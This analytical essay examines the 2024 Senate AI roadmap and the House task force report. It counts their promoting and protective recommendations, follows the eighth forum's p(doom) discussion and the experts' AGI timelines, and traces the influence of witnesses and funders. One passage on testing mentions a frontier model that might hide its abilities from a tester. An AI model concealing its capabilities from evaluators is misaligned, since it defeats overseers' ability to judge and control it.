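The recommendations are more informative. The table counts each item in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's lists as one recommendation. The chapters on elections and privacy have no lists, so each paragraph there is counted instead. A recommendation is classed as promoting AI if its main aim is to fund, build or spread the technology, and as protective if its main aim is to test AI, limit it or shield people from harm.

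| Chapter | Promotes | Protects | Both or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | 23 | 5 | 4 | 32 |
| AI and the Workforce | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| High Impact Uses of AI | 2 | 11 | 5 | 18 |
| Elections and Democracy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Privacy and Liability | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | 0 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Safeguarding Against AI Risks | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
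| National Security | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| All chapters | 36 | 39 | 15 | 90 |

The total is consistent with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's count of more than 80. MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost* also gives 18 for the chapter on high-impact uses.

The senators made slightly more protective recommendations (39) than promoting ones (36), but they were much firmer about promotion. Of the promoting recommendations, 22 propose spending, call outright for legislation or back a particular bill. Only 10 of the protective ones do, and five of those are spending items in the innovation chapter, such as money for the federal AI Safety Institute. Most of the other 29 protective recommendations ask someone to "consider", "explore" or "review" something.

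The senators used the word "encourages" for nearly everything, including spending, so the firmness of a recommendation depends on the verb that follows. They encouraged the Appropriations Committee to reach $32 billion a year, a target they took from an earlier commission, "as soon as possible". On discrimination, they encouraged committees to "explore how AI may affect some parts of our population differently".

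Another reader would sort some items differently. Money for testing AI, for example, protects the public, but reliable tests also help companies sell their products. Moving a few items would change the totals but not the large gap in firmness. More seriously, the count gives every item the same weight, so the senators' support for a comprehensive federal privacy law counts as much as their wish for AI tools that help officials apply procurement rules. The count also leaves out paragraphs outside the lists, including the $32 billion target and a passage on AI-aided bioweapons.

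Counting words is easier but less reliable. *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), published by Friends of the Earth, includes a comment by Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, who found "innovation" 28 times in the roadmap and "bias" three times, two of them in the appendix. But at least nine of the 28 are in names, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows or a think tank that employed a forum participant, and "risk" appears more than 30 times. Overton's point about tone is stronger. The senators acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about AI's unequal effects, though he thought biased systems might deny millions of people fair access to jobs, housing and loans.

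### A worked sample: six bullets on risk

The six bullets under "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" show how the sorting works. "Study" means committees would look into a question, and "preparation" means they would help build something a later rule could use.

| Subject | Verb | Aim | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and standards for testing AI's capabilities | "Support efforts" | Protects | Preparation |
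| Open and closed ways of releasing a model | "Investigate" | Unclear | Study |
| When to require testing before release | "Develop an analytical framework" | Protects | Preparation |
| A centre for sharing information about AI risks | "Explore" | Protects | Study |
| A capabilities-based risk regime | "Consider" | Protects | Study |
| Research on managing AI's risks | "Develop legislation" | Protects | Legislation |

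The second bullet could favour either innovation or protection, because a committee that investigated open models might decide to restrict or encourage them. Only the last bullet recommends a bill, which would advance research and give developers and users better tools for managing risk. If committees followed the six bullets exactly, no company would have to test a model or hold one back.

The verbs show how firmly the senators committed to a proposal, but not how much it would change. Legislation on research would change little for most AI companies, whereas a capabilities-based regime could one day keep a product off the market. A committee that took "consider" seriously might therefore produce a stricter law than one told to "develop legislation".

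### The House report's balance

The House task force's report has a neutral title, and none of its chapter titles contains "innovation" or "risk". The first chapter covers the government's own use of AI, and the sixth covers civil rights and civil liberties, which have no chapter in the Senate roadmap. The task force's seven principles include both promoting innovation and protecting people from harm.

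Civil rights groups received this report more warmly. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the members' acknowledgement that AI was already harming people through discrimination and surveillance, particularly when police used facial recognition. Wiley thanked Jeffries and Lieu for ensuring that the task force considered civil rights. Both still wanted more concrete action. Wiley asked for regular testing and a ban on biased AI.

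Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thought the members had described bias and job loss well but proposed little to deal with them. She called the report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption", including in fields where nobody had yet shown that large AI systems help. The findings on national security and the power grid troubled her most, because companies building AI for those purposes already faced few legal obstacles.

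Business groups were pleased with the method. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) describes the findings as closely aligned with the Chamber's own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". This praise supports Brennan's reading, though praise from business doesn't show that a policy is bad for the public. The House members discussed harm at greater length than the senators, but many of their remedies were also studies, standards and research.

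### The eighth forum's new name

The senators changed the language of danger most visibly when they renamed one forum. Its original title appears on the cover of Omaar's briefing, *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023). Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) used the same title the day before the meeting. The roadmap calls the forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" throughout, in the list of topics, the chapter heading, the list of participants and the summary.

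The new title omits "doomsday" and "alignment", the task of making AI systems behave as people intend, though Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, had introduced the session as one on long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". He expected participants to discuss the push for "Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI", treating the two terms as equivalent, and asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed AGI down.

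The roadmap's headings do not show that senators spent a morning discussing extreme risks from AI, but the senators' summary does mention them. According to the summary, the forum examined how to "prevent doomsday scenarios", and participants "varied substantially" in how worried they were about catastrophic and existential risks.

The senators gave no reason for the change. They may have wanted a calmer title that all four could agree on, or one that matched a chapter about testing all kinds of AI. Some participants had also objected to a narrow idea of doomsday. Okezue Bell of Fidutam, a group that campaigns for responsible technology, wanted the idea to include algorithmic injustice and "digital sweatshops" as well as all-powerful AI and bioweapons.

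### The case for present harms

People who put present harms first start from evidence of those harms. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), Venzke gave the example of tenant-screening software, which can attach one person's eviction or criminal record to someone with a similar name. He said these errors fall hardest on Black and Latino people. Someone who loses a home this way needs to be told that a computer made the decision and needs a person who can correct it, however close AGI is.

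In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, her testimony to the eighth forum, Haven (2023) told senators that scenarios of a superintelligence beyond human control, which she equated with AGI, "should not distract Congress" from harms Americans were already suffering. Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, pointed to racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She argued that forecasts of technology become less certain the further ahead they reach, and that nobody can prove or disprove a hypothetical threat. Officials who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city, but she saw no comparable evidence for an uncontrollable superintelligence.

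Haven called doomsday a possible risk. Her argument is strong against making it Congress's main concern, but weaker against preparing for it at all. If lawmakers waited for evidence as clear as Hiroshima, they would be waiting for a disaster. Haven described a better way to get evidence, in which researchers tested whether AI could help create poisons and learned something about an extreme risk without anyone being hurt.

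The shadow report *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* made the broadest accusation of industry influence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates released it on May 20, 2024, five days after the roadmap (EPIC, 2024). They grouped 206 sources under 11 subjects, including racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, poverty and climate change, and wanted enforceable law on each.

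The coalition blamed the private forums for the roadmap's priorities. By its count, 41% of the participants had ties to the technology industry. Unions, academics and civil rights groups attended, but the coalition thought the senators had marginalised their interests. It noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead AI Now, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that used up time Congress could have spent passing laws. They feared that much of the $32 billion would strengthen the companies that already owned the computing power.

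Some of the coalition's charges are overstated. Friends of the Earth and its partners wrote that the senators had failed "to commit to any regulatory guardrails", but the senators supported a federal privacy law that would limit how much data companies collect. The coalition also listed the environment among the subjects left out altogether, but the senators wanted official surveys to cover data centres' energy use and asked committees to address AI's rising demand for power. The reasons they gave were competition with China and energy prices, not the climate.

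The evidence of lobbying doesn't show that a company wrote or changed a particular passage. The text itself is better evidence for the coalition's view, because its recommendations for promoting innovation are firmer than its protective ones. But this difference could also be because two Republicans and two Democrats found it easier to agree on research spending than on rules.

### Replies from industry and free-market groups

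Some of the roadmap's supporters denied that more regulation would have meant better protection. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised the senators for avoiding "AI scaremongering" and a single federal AI agency. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued that Europe had regulated strictly before it encouraged innovation and now feared it could not catch up. She accepted that some problems might need new rules. For others, she preferred guidelines and incentives, citing a House bill to support privacy-protecting technologies as an example.

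A research grant may sometimes protect privacy better than a new paperwork requirement, so the number of rules in a policy is an unreliable measure of how well it protects people. But wider access to technology does little for a tenant whose screening report includes someone else's eviction record, because landlords and screening companies already have that access. The tenant needs a right to challenge the result.

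Other free-market critics thought the senators had gone too far. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, liked the plans to train workers and measure AI's economic effects. But he objected to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", and singled out the proposals for export controls and nuclear-style secrecy. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the document a "wish list" and highlighted its price of at least $32 billion a year.

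Mittelsteadt and Omaar agreed with Haven that policy should not start from apocalyptic scenarios, but drew nearly opposite conclusions. Haven wanted Congress to regulate the AI systems people already use, while Mittelsteadt wanted it to concentrate on spreading AI quickly and responsibly. Scepticism about AGI is compatible with both policies, so it is not an argument for either.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

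The distraction argument has two versions. One is that frightening stories about the future make the public less concerned about discrimination or job loss. The other is that these stories take up the time of lawmakers, officials and funders, even if the public stays concerned.

There is good evidence against the first version. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. People who saw the existential headlines became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants in every group considered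 immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

However, in the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of news coverage.

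Congress may behave differently from the public because voters can worry about several risks at once, while committees have limited time and a hearing on superintelligence can displace one on tenant screening. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, treats the effect on institutions as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that interest in AI and fear of extinction rose together after ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT may have caused both.

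The two congressional documents offer little support for the view that AGI drew attention away from present harms. Only one of the senators' nine forums was on long-term risk. Of their 39 protective recommendations, one is about AGI, and most deal with problems that already existed in 2024, such as fraud, deepfakes and the misuse of personal data. The House task force's report has a chapter on civil rights but none on AGI. If present harms received too little attention, spending on research and defence is a more likely reason than AGI.

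Speculation about benefits could also distract lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024. At the first, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caution. Leach concluded that such promises made current harms easier to ignore. This conclusion rests on a close reading of selected statements, which can show a pattern in how people talked about AI but not how much it influenced a bill. The senators' roadmap begins similarly, with AI's capacity to "revolutionize" science, medicine and agriculture.

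### Work that serves both

According to the senators' summary, several people at the eighth forum rejected the choice between short-term and long-term problems, arguing that work on the short-term ones would provide "better standing and infrastructure to address long-term issues". Haven explained that a law requiring companies to test AI before release, report the results and stop using systems that failed would help a patient facing a biased medical program. It would also give officials trained staff, access to companies and a legal way to refuse a system, all of which they would need if a model could attack the power grid.

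Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a March 2024 letter to the commerce secretary about the federal AI Safety Institute. The signatories, who included the ACLU and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, insisted that work on theoretical risks should begin with the ways AI was already hurting people.

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction also want action on its present harms. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by the AI researchers Brauner and Chan (2023), argued for addressing both, three months after scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. AI Now, which focuses on present harms, and the Future of Life Institute, which warns of extinction, both wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them.

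Experts' worries don't divide neatly into present and future either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. A committee that wanted to follow these experts could not focus only on present risks or only on future ones.

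An auditor can check a hiring program for bias by comparing how it treats similar applicants of different races. That comparison would not show whether a frontier model could help a novice make a pathogen or would hide its abilities from a tester. Those dangers need different tests, and often specialists with security clearances. A law could put both kinds of testing under one office, but Congress would have to fund each and decide what happens when a system fails.

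## Which witnesses and staff shaped the assumptions about AI capabilities

The May 2024 shadow report blamed the Senate roadmap's priorities on who was invited to the AI Insight Forums. The guest list shows which views the senators could hear, but not which ones they accepted. Showing that a participant influenced the roadmap requires finding the same idea in the participant's statement and in the roadmap, then considering where else it might have come from. There is enough evidence to do this for the roadmap's best-known number, $32 billion a year for AI research, but much less for AGI.

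### Who took part in the forums

The roadmap's appendix records 174 attendances across the nine forums. Five people attended twice, so the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group heard from 169 people. The table groups them by the employer listed in the appendix, or the first if there are two. It treats former posts the same as current ones, and classes policy centres as think tanks even if they are housed at a university.

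| Kind of employer | All nine forums | First forum | Eighth forum (AI risks) | Ninth forum (national security) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and consultancies | 67 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Think tanks, advocacy groups and other nonprofits | 51 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Universities and academic institutes | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Unions | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade and professional associations | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
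| Government and military | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 169 | 31 | 17 | 21 |

Companies supplied 40% of the participants. The coalition's figure for participants with ties to the technology industry was 41%, but the two counts measure different things. The company count includes Mastercard and Sony Music. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is counted under nonprofits because he came as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness.

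A person's employer is also a poor guide to their opinions. Margaret Mitchell worked for the AI company Hugging Face, but she told Miller that she had wanted more time on consent and on measuring data scientifically. She said corporations were already good at protecting themselves.

The sources differ on who attended the forums. Miller counted 22 participants at the first and found only two people who spoke at more than one forum. The appendix lists 31 people at the first forum, including second representatives of Meta, Google and Palantir. It also lists five people who attended two forums: Schmidt, Ylli Bajraktari, Alex Karp of Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO. Some of the additional people may have attended without speaking.

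Few senators heard the discussion of AGI. More than 65 attended the first forum, but Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla were the only senators besides the four hosts who came to any part of the eighth. Only the hosts could question the experts at the forums, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Working Groups AI Policy Roadmap Calls for 32B Funding Boost*. Congressional staff were more interested and helped make the room unusually crowded at the eighth forum.

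### The eighth forum

The eighth forum, which the senators later renamed, took place on the morning of December 6, 2023. Its 17 participants included Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, two companies building frontier AI. Robert Playter ran the robot maker Boston Dynamics, Vijay Balasubramaniyan ran the voice-security company Pindrop, and Rocco Casagrande chaired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Andrew Ng and Martin Casado were investors.

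Four were academics: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia, and Alexander Titus of the University of Southern California. Malo Bourgon, Janet Haven, Hodan Omaar, Okezue Bell and Huey-Meei Chang came from nonprofits and policy centres. Ballantyne represented organised labour.

Participants had two hours, one for long-term risks and one for solutions, or about seven minutes each before subtracting the senators' speaking time. They could also submit written statements of up to five pages, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). In his opening text, Schumer asked everyone to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power, which several participants had already used in writing.

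Schumer then asked each participant for a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that advanced AI will be disastrous for humanity, and a matching "p(hope)". He asked about AGI in particular and allowed 30 seconds or less for each answer. One participant told Axios that it was "kind of surreal" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*). Schumer confirmed that the subject came up but would not give his own number.

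The answers varied widely. Several participants said zero, and some people declined to answer. Bourgon's figure was in the double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, because the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all unacceptable. Omaar put the risk in the same range as other dangers nobody had demonstrated, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator.

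Russell rejected the question, arguing that doom is "a decision problem" because people choose what to build. Congress can change what AI companies do, so the risk depends partly on policy. An estimate is still useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, as long as the person giving it says which policies they are assuming.

Schumer's question was also a poor way to find out how capable people expected AI to become. Someone might answer zero because they think nobody will ever build AGI, or because they expect it within five years and think it will be easy to control. The two should give Congress very different advice about jobs, schools and defence. The question also had no time limit, and neither did the roadmap's later request to assess AGI's likelihood.

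### How capable, and how soon

Schumer asked in his opening text how many more breakthroughs like the one behind ChatGPT it would take to get from current systems to superintelligence. Kaplan and Russell differed on this in their written statements.

Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, described AI progress as fairly predictable and dependent on training data, computation and better algorithms. In 2019, several of Anthropic's founders had worked out "scaling laws", which describe how AI systems improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so companies could afford to use much more computation. If the trend held, developers might need money more than new ideas.

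Kaplan expected AI's impact to be comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and thought it might begin within ten years. But he acknowledged that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong. He saw no imminent danger in the systems of 2023 and did not use the term AGI.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, was less sure that scaling would be enough. He thought large language models were probably one piece of the AGI puzzle, but that nobody knew exactly what they contributed or what else was needed. He said claims that AGI was near were hard to check, because an answer that looked original might be a blend of existing text. Still, he reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year now thought AGI was much closer than they had before. In the first three months of 2023, eight organisations had raised $20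 billion to build it, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period. He argued that it was better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) gave the clearest range of dates. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, placed AGI between "a few years" and "a few decades" away. LeCun is well known for doubting that AI threatens humanity, so the range did not come only from people worried about AI. It is also very wide. Congress would need emergency laws if it expected AGI in three years, but could start by funding research if it expected AGI in 30.

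Bengio thought AI could become dangerous before it reached AGI, because a system that could design a lethal, highly transmissible virus would be very dangerous even if it was bad at most other things. He also noted how quickly AI had progressed. The most advanced model in 2019 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later similar but larger systems could write software.

Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told the senators that a growing number of researchers thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade, and possible within a few years, though he admitted that such forecasts are notoriously difficult. His main argument was that computers quickly and permanently surpassed humans at chess once they had learned to play it well, and he expected the same to happen with science, persuasion and planning how to gain power. He said the most likely result, without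 much better methods of control, was human extinction. The chess example does show that human ability is not a natural ceiling, but the comparison is limited, because a chess program can play itself millions of times and gets the result at once, while science gives slower and less certain feedback.

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, gave no date for AGI and saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. He wanted people to estimate the risk of a feared disaster by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities. As an illustration, he gave a leading AI system less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a goal that involved wiping out humanity over the next century. He put the chance that other leading systems would fail to spot or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and gave the same figure for the chance that it would gain the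 means to kill everyone. Multiplying these estimates gives a risk of less than 1 in 10 million.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The method is useful because it shows where people disagree. If each of the three estimates were 10%, the result would be one in a thousand. The estimates depend on how capable the system is. An AI much better than people at hacking and persuasion would find it easier to hide from other systems and to reach dangerous weapons, so someone who shares Bourgon's expectations would reject Ng's figures for those two steps. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction.

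Press accounts differ on whether attendees thought AGI was near. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported a clear divide, with some participants doubting that AGI would come in the near term. Bell told Miller that many attendees thought AGI could come very soon, and that the dispute was more about whether it should be the main doomsday scenario. The written statements of Bengio, Bourgon and Kaplan support Bell's account, but those three may not have been typical.

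The senators could therefore have told their colleagues that several prominent researchers thought human-level AI might be only a few years away and that others disagreed. But their summary of the eighth forum described how worried people were, not how soon anyone expected AGI, and the rest of the roadmap doesn't mention that anyone at the forums had given a date.

### Calm experts and conflicts of interest

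Schumer said after the forum that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected, Axios reported. He did not name them. They could have been company executives, or critics of the industry who worried more about present harms.

Russell suspected that financial interests explained some of the lack of concern about extreme risks. He told Miller that the people who gave a p(doom) of zero "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that the senators had asked people with a reason to deny extreme risks to discuss them. He also complained that many people saw no risk even though nobody claimed to know how to control AGI.

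The pattern Russell saw cannot explain every case, because Kaplan and Mądry had as large a stake in advanced AI as anyone in the room, and both wrote about catastrophic risks. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) is mainly about those risks. Ng suspected the opposite motive, that large companies exaggerate the danger to get regulations that keep out smaller rivals, and that nonprofits exaggerate it to raise money. According to people who spoke to Miller, those in the room quickly dismissed the idea that fear of AI was a strategy to limit competition.

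Almost everyone at the forum had something to gain or lose, including professors with research grants. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's argument carefully, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but two hours left little time for checking.

Omaar came from a think tank rather than a company. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she called it misleading to claim that AI developers were "playing God". She was partly disagreeing with Schumer, the forum's host, who had used the phrase "digital god" in his opening text.

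*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points that Schumer thought everyone could accept. One was that research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. Some participants had just put the risk at zero, so they may not have agreed. Five months later, the roadmap recommended legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities. This recommendation probably came from Schumer's point, though it does not use the words "alignment" or "existential".

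### Where the $32 billion came from

The $32 billion spending figure is the clearest case of the roadmap adopting an idea from a source. In its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research each year, from $8 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $32 billion in 2026, and then keeping it at that level. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group credited the commission when it adopted the $32 billion figure in May 2024, more than halfway through fiscal year 2024.

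Two of the commission's leaders took part in the forums. Schmidt had been its chair, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023) identifies Bajraktari as the commission's former director. Bajraktari told the senators in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that he and Schmidt had since founded the Special Competitive Studies Project.

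Both attended the first forum. Bajraktari, who had led the commission's staff, also attended the second, on innovation. According to the senators' summary, "all of the attendees agreed" there that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended. The 21 attendees included civil rights leaders, a union official and several academics, so support went well beyond the commission's former leaders. But many worked for universities and companies that might receive some of the money.

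Schmidt returned for the ninth forum, on national security. In his written statement, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, he recalled speaking at the first forum about promoting American innovation and exploring suitable safeguards. According to Miller, Schumer put the first few questions at the ninth forum to Schmidt, and Schmidt and most of the industry's representatives called for more government funding. His return and Schumer's early questions to him are evidence of unusual access.

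It is harder to show that the access changed anything. The commission's report had been public since 2021, and the senators could have taken the number from it without meeting either man. Schmidt's contact with Schumer also predated the forums. *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, reports that when Schumer drafted a plan in 2019 to spend $100 billion on advanced technology, he said he had "received input" from Schmidt. The forums may have mattered mostly because they let the senators cite unanimous agreement among the participants.

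### Where the trail ends for AGI

The senators credited nobody for their two passages on AGI, so the only evidence of who shaped them is resemblance and timing. In the table, "documented" means the senators named their source.

| Idea | Who raised something similar | What the senators did | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for research | National Security Commission on AI | Adopted it | Documented |
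| Monitoring adversaries' AGI | Perhaps Hannas and Chang | Asked committees to consider strengthening it | Possible |
| Defining and assessing AGI | Young and Ng | Asked committees to do both | Possible |
| Rules that depend on capabilities | Kaplan and Bourgon | Asked committees to consider them | Plausible |
| Proof of safety from developers | Bengio and Russell | Asked when the law should require tests | Much weaker than the proposal |
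| Rules for applications, not the technology | Ng | Preferred rules based on capabilities | Not adopted |

The first AGI passage concerns intelligence agencies' monitoring of AI that adversaries develop. One possible source is Hannas and Chang (2023). Chang specializes in Chinese science and technology at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, the two explained that they monitor threats from Chinese AI, and addressed the government's role in AI safety and national security. But the senators had also held a classified briefing on AI that summer and discussed China at the ninth forum, and either could have led to the passage.

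The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of the 17 participants, omitting Chang and Ballantyne. The roadmap's appendix later linked to Chang's statement.

The best clue to the second passage is a remark by Todd Young, one of the four senators. After the eighth forum, he told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that it would help to have both "a vocabulary" and "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels", the Washington Examiner reported. The roadmap makes much the same requests when it asks committees to define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks. Ng had also urged Congress to fund agencies such as NIST and the Department of Energy to develop realistic risk scenarios and estimate the chance of each.

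The eighth forum also showed why the senators thought that AGI had no agreed definition. Bengio defined it as autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. Russell's stricter definition required a machine to at least equal human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". Schumer's "digital god" went far beyond both definitions. A reporter told about the discussion described AGI as AI smarter than the average person. Bengio's and Russell's definitions are close enough that a committee could have started from them, but the senators did not relay either one.

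The forums more clearly influenced the passages about regulation, where the senators mentioned rival proposals to regulate AI by computation and by use. Bengio had argued for using computation as a proxy for danger, since regulators often can't know what a system will do before it exists. Ng replied, in effect, that this was like regulating electric motors by horsepower, because a small model can give dangerous medical advice just as a small motor can power a dangerous medical device. The senators preferred rules based on capabilities to either proposal.

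This approach resembles the policy that Kaplan described to them. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more catastrophic harm a model could do, the stricter the precautions, and the company must pause training if it can't meet them. Kaplan suggested that such policies could be a test case for later regulation. If the senators took the idea from him, an AI company helped shape how Congress might define a dangerous model. But Bourgon, who wanted much stronger controls, also asked for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the idea was common in AI policy by late 2023.

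Attendance did not guarantee influence over the roadmap. Bengio and Russell both wanted developers to prove that a powerful system was safe. Bengio wanted to require that proof before full training and to give regulators an off-switch. The senators only asked committees to work out when testing before release might be necessary. Bourgon asked for an international coalition to prevent smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe, but the roadmap contains no such proposal.

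The available records don't show how the forum discussions led to the finished text. The senators have not published drafts or transcripts of the discussions, and the roadmap does not identify who wrote it. Mowshowitz's guess that someone involved cared about extreme risks may be right, but these records don't show who that was.

### The House's witnesses

The House task force consulted more than 100 experts, and Appendix II of its report lists the panels and their speakers. None of the panels was on AGI. The closest was on open models, and its speakers included the policy researcher Tim Fist and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former member of OpenAI's board.

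The task force heard from some people with strong views on AGI in roundtables with chief executives and experts. They included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose companies both want to build very capable AI. Members also heard from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had called for a pause in 2023, and the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent of AI regulation. The list of panels doesn't show whether anyone asked them when AGI might arrive.

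Altman and Clark had also taken part in the Senate's first forum, and Andreessen and Tegmark in its second. The two chambers therefore drew partly on the same people, but only the senators asked for a definition of AGI. Meeting these four people was not enough to give AGI a prominent place in the House report.

The choice of panel topics probably mattered more than the choice of speakers, because an expert at a session on health care will usually discuss health care, even if AGI worries them more. The senators set aside two hours for long-term risks and asked directly about AGI. The task force organised its work by sector, so it was likely to get advice about those sectors.

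The House's approach is close to what Ng had recommended to the Senate, which was to set strict rules for medical devices and lending software and none for the underlying technology. Many business groups and free-market think tanks wanted the same thing, and agencies already regulated most of those products, so the House members may not have taken the approach from Ng.

### Staff and who pays them

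Congressional staff choose many of the witnesses, prepare the questions and draft most long policy documents. At the eighth forum, Schumer thanked his three partners' staffs for helping to organise it, but he didn't name anyone, and no aide's name appears in the roadmap.

The House members were more open. Dean Alderucci, Alan McQuinn and two other aides, Stringer and Hsueh, led the staff work on their report. Alderucci had studied AI and patents at Carnegie Mellon University. McQuinn had been an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that employs Omaar and generally opposes heavy regulation. Three people from the think tank also spoke at the Senate's forums. But a former job is weak evidence of what an aide believes, and the members of both parties had to approve the report.

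Outside organisations pay some of the congressional aides who work on AI. Such organisations have long funded scientists to spend a year or more in congressional offices, which often can't afford their own specialists. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from AI's present harms to the risk of human extinction. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says that its funders do not choose its fellows or where they work.

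A second group of staff had closer ties to the roadmap. Politico reported in December 2023 that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in the Senate with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Two of them worked for Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who wrote the roadmap with Schumer and Young. The companies did not employ the fellows, since the association ran the programme, but had an obvious interest in the laws those offices might write.

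The two groups of funders probably wanted different things. Open Philanthropy had spent years supporting work on catastrophic risks from AI, while the companies wanted to sell AI and mostly hoped for light or predictable rules. The roadmap includes a request to assess AGI, which would suit Open Philanthropy, and far firmer support for research spending, which would suit the companies. But Politico published both articles months before the senators released the roadmap, so neither article can show whether a fellow drafted any of it. A fellow may also have persuaded a senator with a good argument, which is why offices want specialists.

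## How the assumptions compare with forecasts and with later events

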